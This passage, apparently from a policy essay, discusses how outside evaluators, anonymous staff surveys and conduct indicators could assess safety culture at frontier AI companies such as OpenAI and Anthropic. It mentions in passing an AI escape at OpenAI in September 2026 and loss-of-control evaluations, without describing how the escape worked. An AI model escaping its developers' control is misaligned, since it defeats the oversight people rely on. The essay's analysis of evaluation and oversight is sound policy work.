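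- **OpenAI.** The company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised on 12 September.

These placements are too recent to have produced much. The main published findings by outsiders with deep access come from earlier work, such as METR's pilot and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Those findings are mostly about what the models might do, and less about how staff treat a colleague who objects.

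### Can evaluators stay independent?

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work. In their view, frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

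Anthropic's arrangements may not meet all these conditions. Accenture agreed in December 2025 to help sell Claude to large companies, which looks like significant other business. Anthropic can also require redactions, which could conflict with editorial control, depending on how narrowly it uses that power. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, since none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

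A company can also influence the findings by choosing what evaluators examine, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. Random sampling would make this harder. Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff had handled 200 severe alerts and broken the new 30-minute rule on pausing tests in ten of them. If OpenAI picked 20 cases for an evaluator to read, it could leave out all ten, but an evaluator who picked 20 at random would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one violation.

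This would fit the method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo had loss of control in mind, but evaluators could test a claim about culture, such as "our responders follow the 30-minute rule", in the same way. Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

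The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also makes a fair point, since six people with company laptops could spend months reading messages without learning anything another team could confirm. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes.

Independent auditors have a narrower job than embedded evaluators. Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. The yearly audits that Illinois will require also cover internal controls. An auditor can confirm from the minutes that a safety committee met before a launch, but an evaluator who attended the meeting could report whether anybody felt free to object.

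### A survey that nobody has published

Anonymous surveys would be the cheapest way to learn what hundreds of employees think, but none of the five companies appears to have published one about safety. The Future of Life Institute's questions are not a substitute, because each company answers them officially. Anthropic has published research on how AI is changing its employees' work, so it evidently can study its own staff and share the results.

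An organisation can publish unflattering findings about its own culture, as NASA did in 2004, a year after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It released an outside firm's assessment, based partly on a workforce survey. The firm reported that people did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with managers.

An AI company that followed NASA's example would have to publish the response rate too. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees reply and 90 per cent of them say they could stop a launch without harming their careers. The figure for the whole company could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, because nobody knows what the other 400 think. Frightened employees may be the least likely to answer, especially if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. An outside firm, rather than the company, should therefore run the survey and hold the individual answers.

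### A workable set of indicators

Surveys record opinions, so outsiders also need facts about what a company did. Of the six indicators below, five measure conduct and one comes from a survey. Companies already have most of the data needed.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first warning to action | Security and testing teams, in their alerts and messages | Start the clock at the formal report, or count a meeting as action |
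| Share of launches delayed for safety | Product managers and the board's safety committee | Set unrealistic dates, or relabel ordinary delays |
| How each reported concern was resolved | Managers, hotline staff and the board | Close cases without changing anything, or steer people away from the formal channel |
| Share of serious incidents the company found before outsiders did | The security team, and the victims | Classify the incidents that outsiders found as minor |
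| Later careers of people who raised concerns | The personnel department | Compare them with a group that was already doing badly |
| Share of staff who say they could stop a launch, by team | An outside survey firm | Run the survey just after good news |

By the first indicator, OpenAI reacted much faster to the September 2026 escape than to the signs its staff had seen in May. A company should publish its longest response time as well as the median, because a median can hide a long delay. If staff act on nine warnings within a day and ignore a tenth for eight weeks, the median is still no more than a day.

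The share of delayed launches is harder to interpret. A company that never delays a launch may be reckless, or it may finish its tests early. The number of launches is also small. If a company delayed two of its ten launches last year, its underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 3 to 56 per cent, so a change from two delays to one would mean almost nothing. A short account of each delay, including who asked for it and what the company learned in the extra time, would be more useful than the percentage.

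A company should not aim to accept every concern people raise, because some are mistaken. It could instead record whether each person received a written answer with reasons, and whether that answer addressed the danger. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring got an answer, but they said it was about the schedule.

Personnel records would show whether employees who raise concerns do worse afterwards. If 20 of 100 employees who raised concerns left within two years, compared with 10 of 100 similar colleagues, somebody should find out why. Managers might have punished them, or they might have left in disappointment. If only five had raised concerns, the comparison would prove nothing and might identify them, so only an evaluator or a board committee should see the details.

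### When measures become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people. Bonuses for low injury counts, for example, encourage workers to hide injuries. An AI company that wanted a good score could train its staff to give the right answers, hold drills that taught them nothing, and delay one unimportant model each year.

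Companies are less likely to cheat if little depends on any single number. Managers should not receive bonuses for good survey results, and a regulator could respond to a bad result by asking questions rather than imposing a fine. Choosing indicators that are hard to fake together also helps. If a company reports more safety delays while fewer of its staff say they could stop a launch, an evaluator would have reason to read the files on those delays.

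Some gaming would even be useful, because a company that shortened its response times only to impress outsiders would still be responding faster, provided the times were measured from the first real warning. Companies should all use the same starting point, which the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could set. Outsiders could then compare how quickly companies reacted to the same kind of event.
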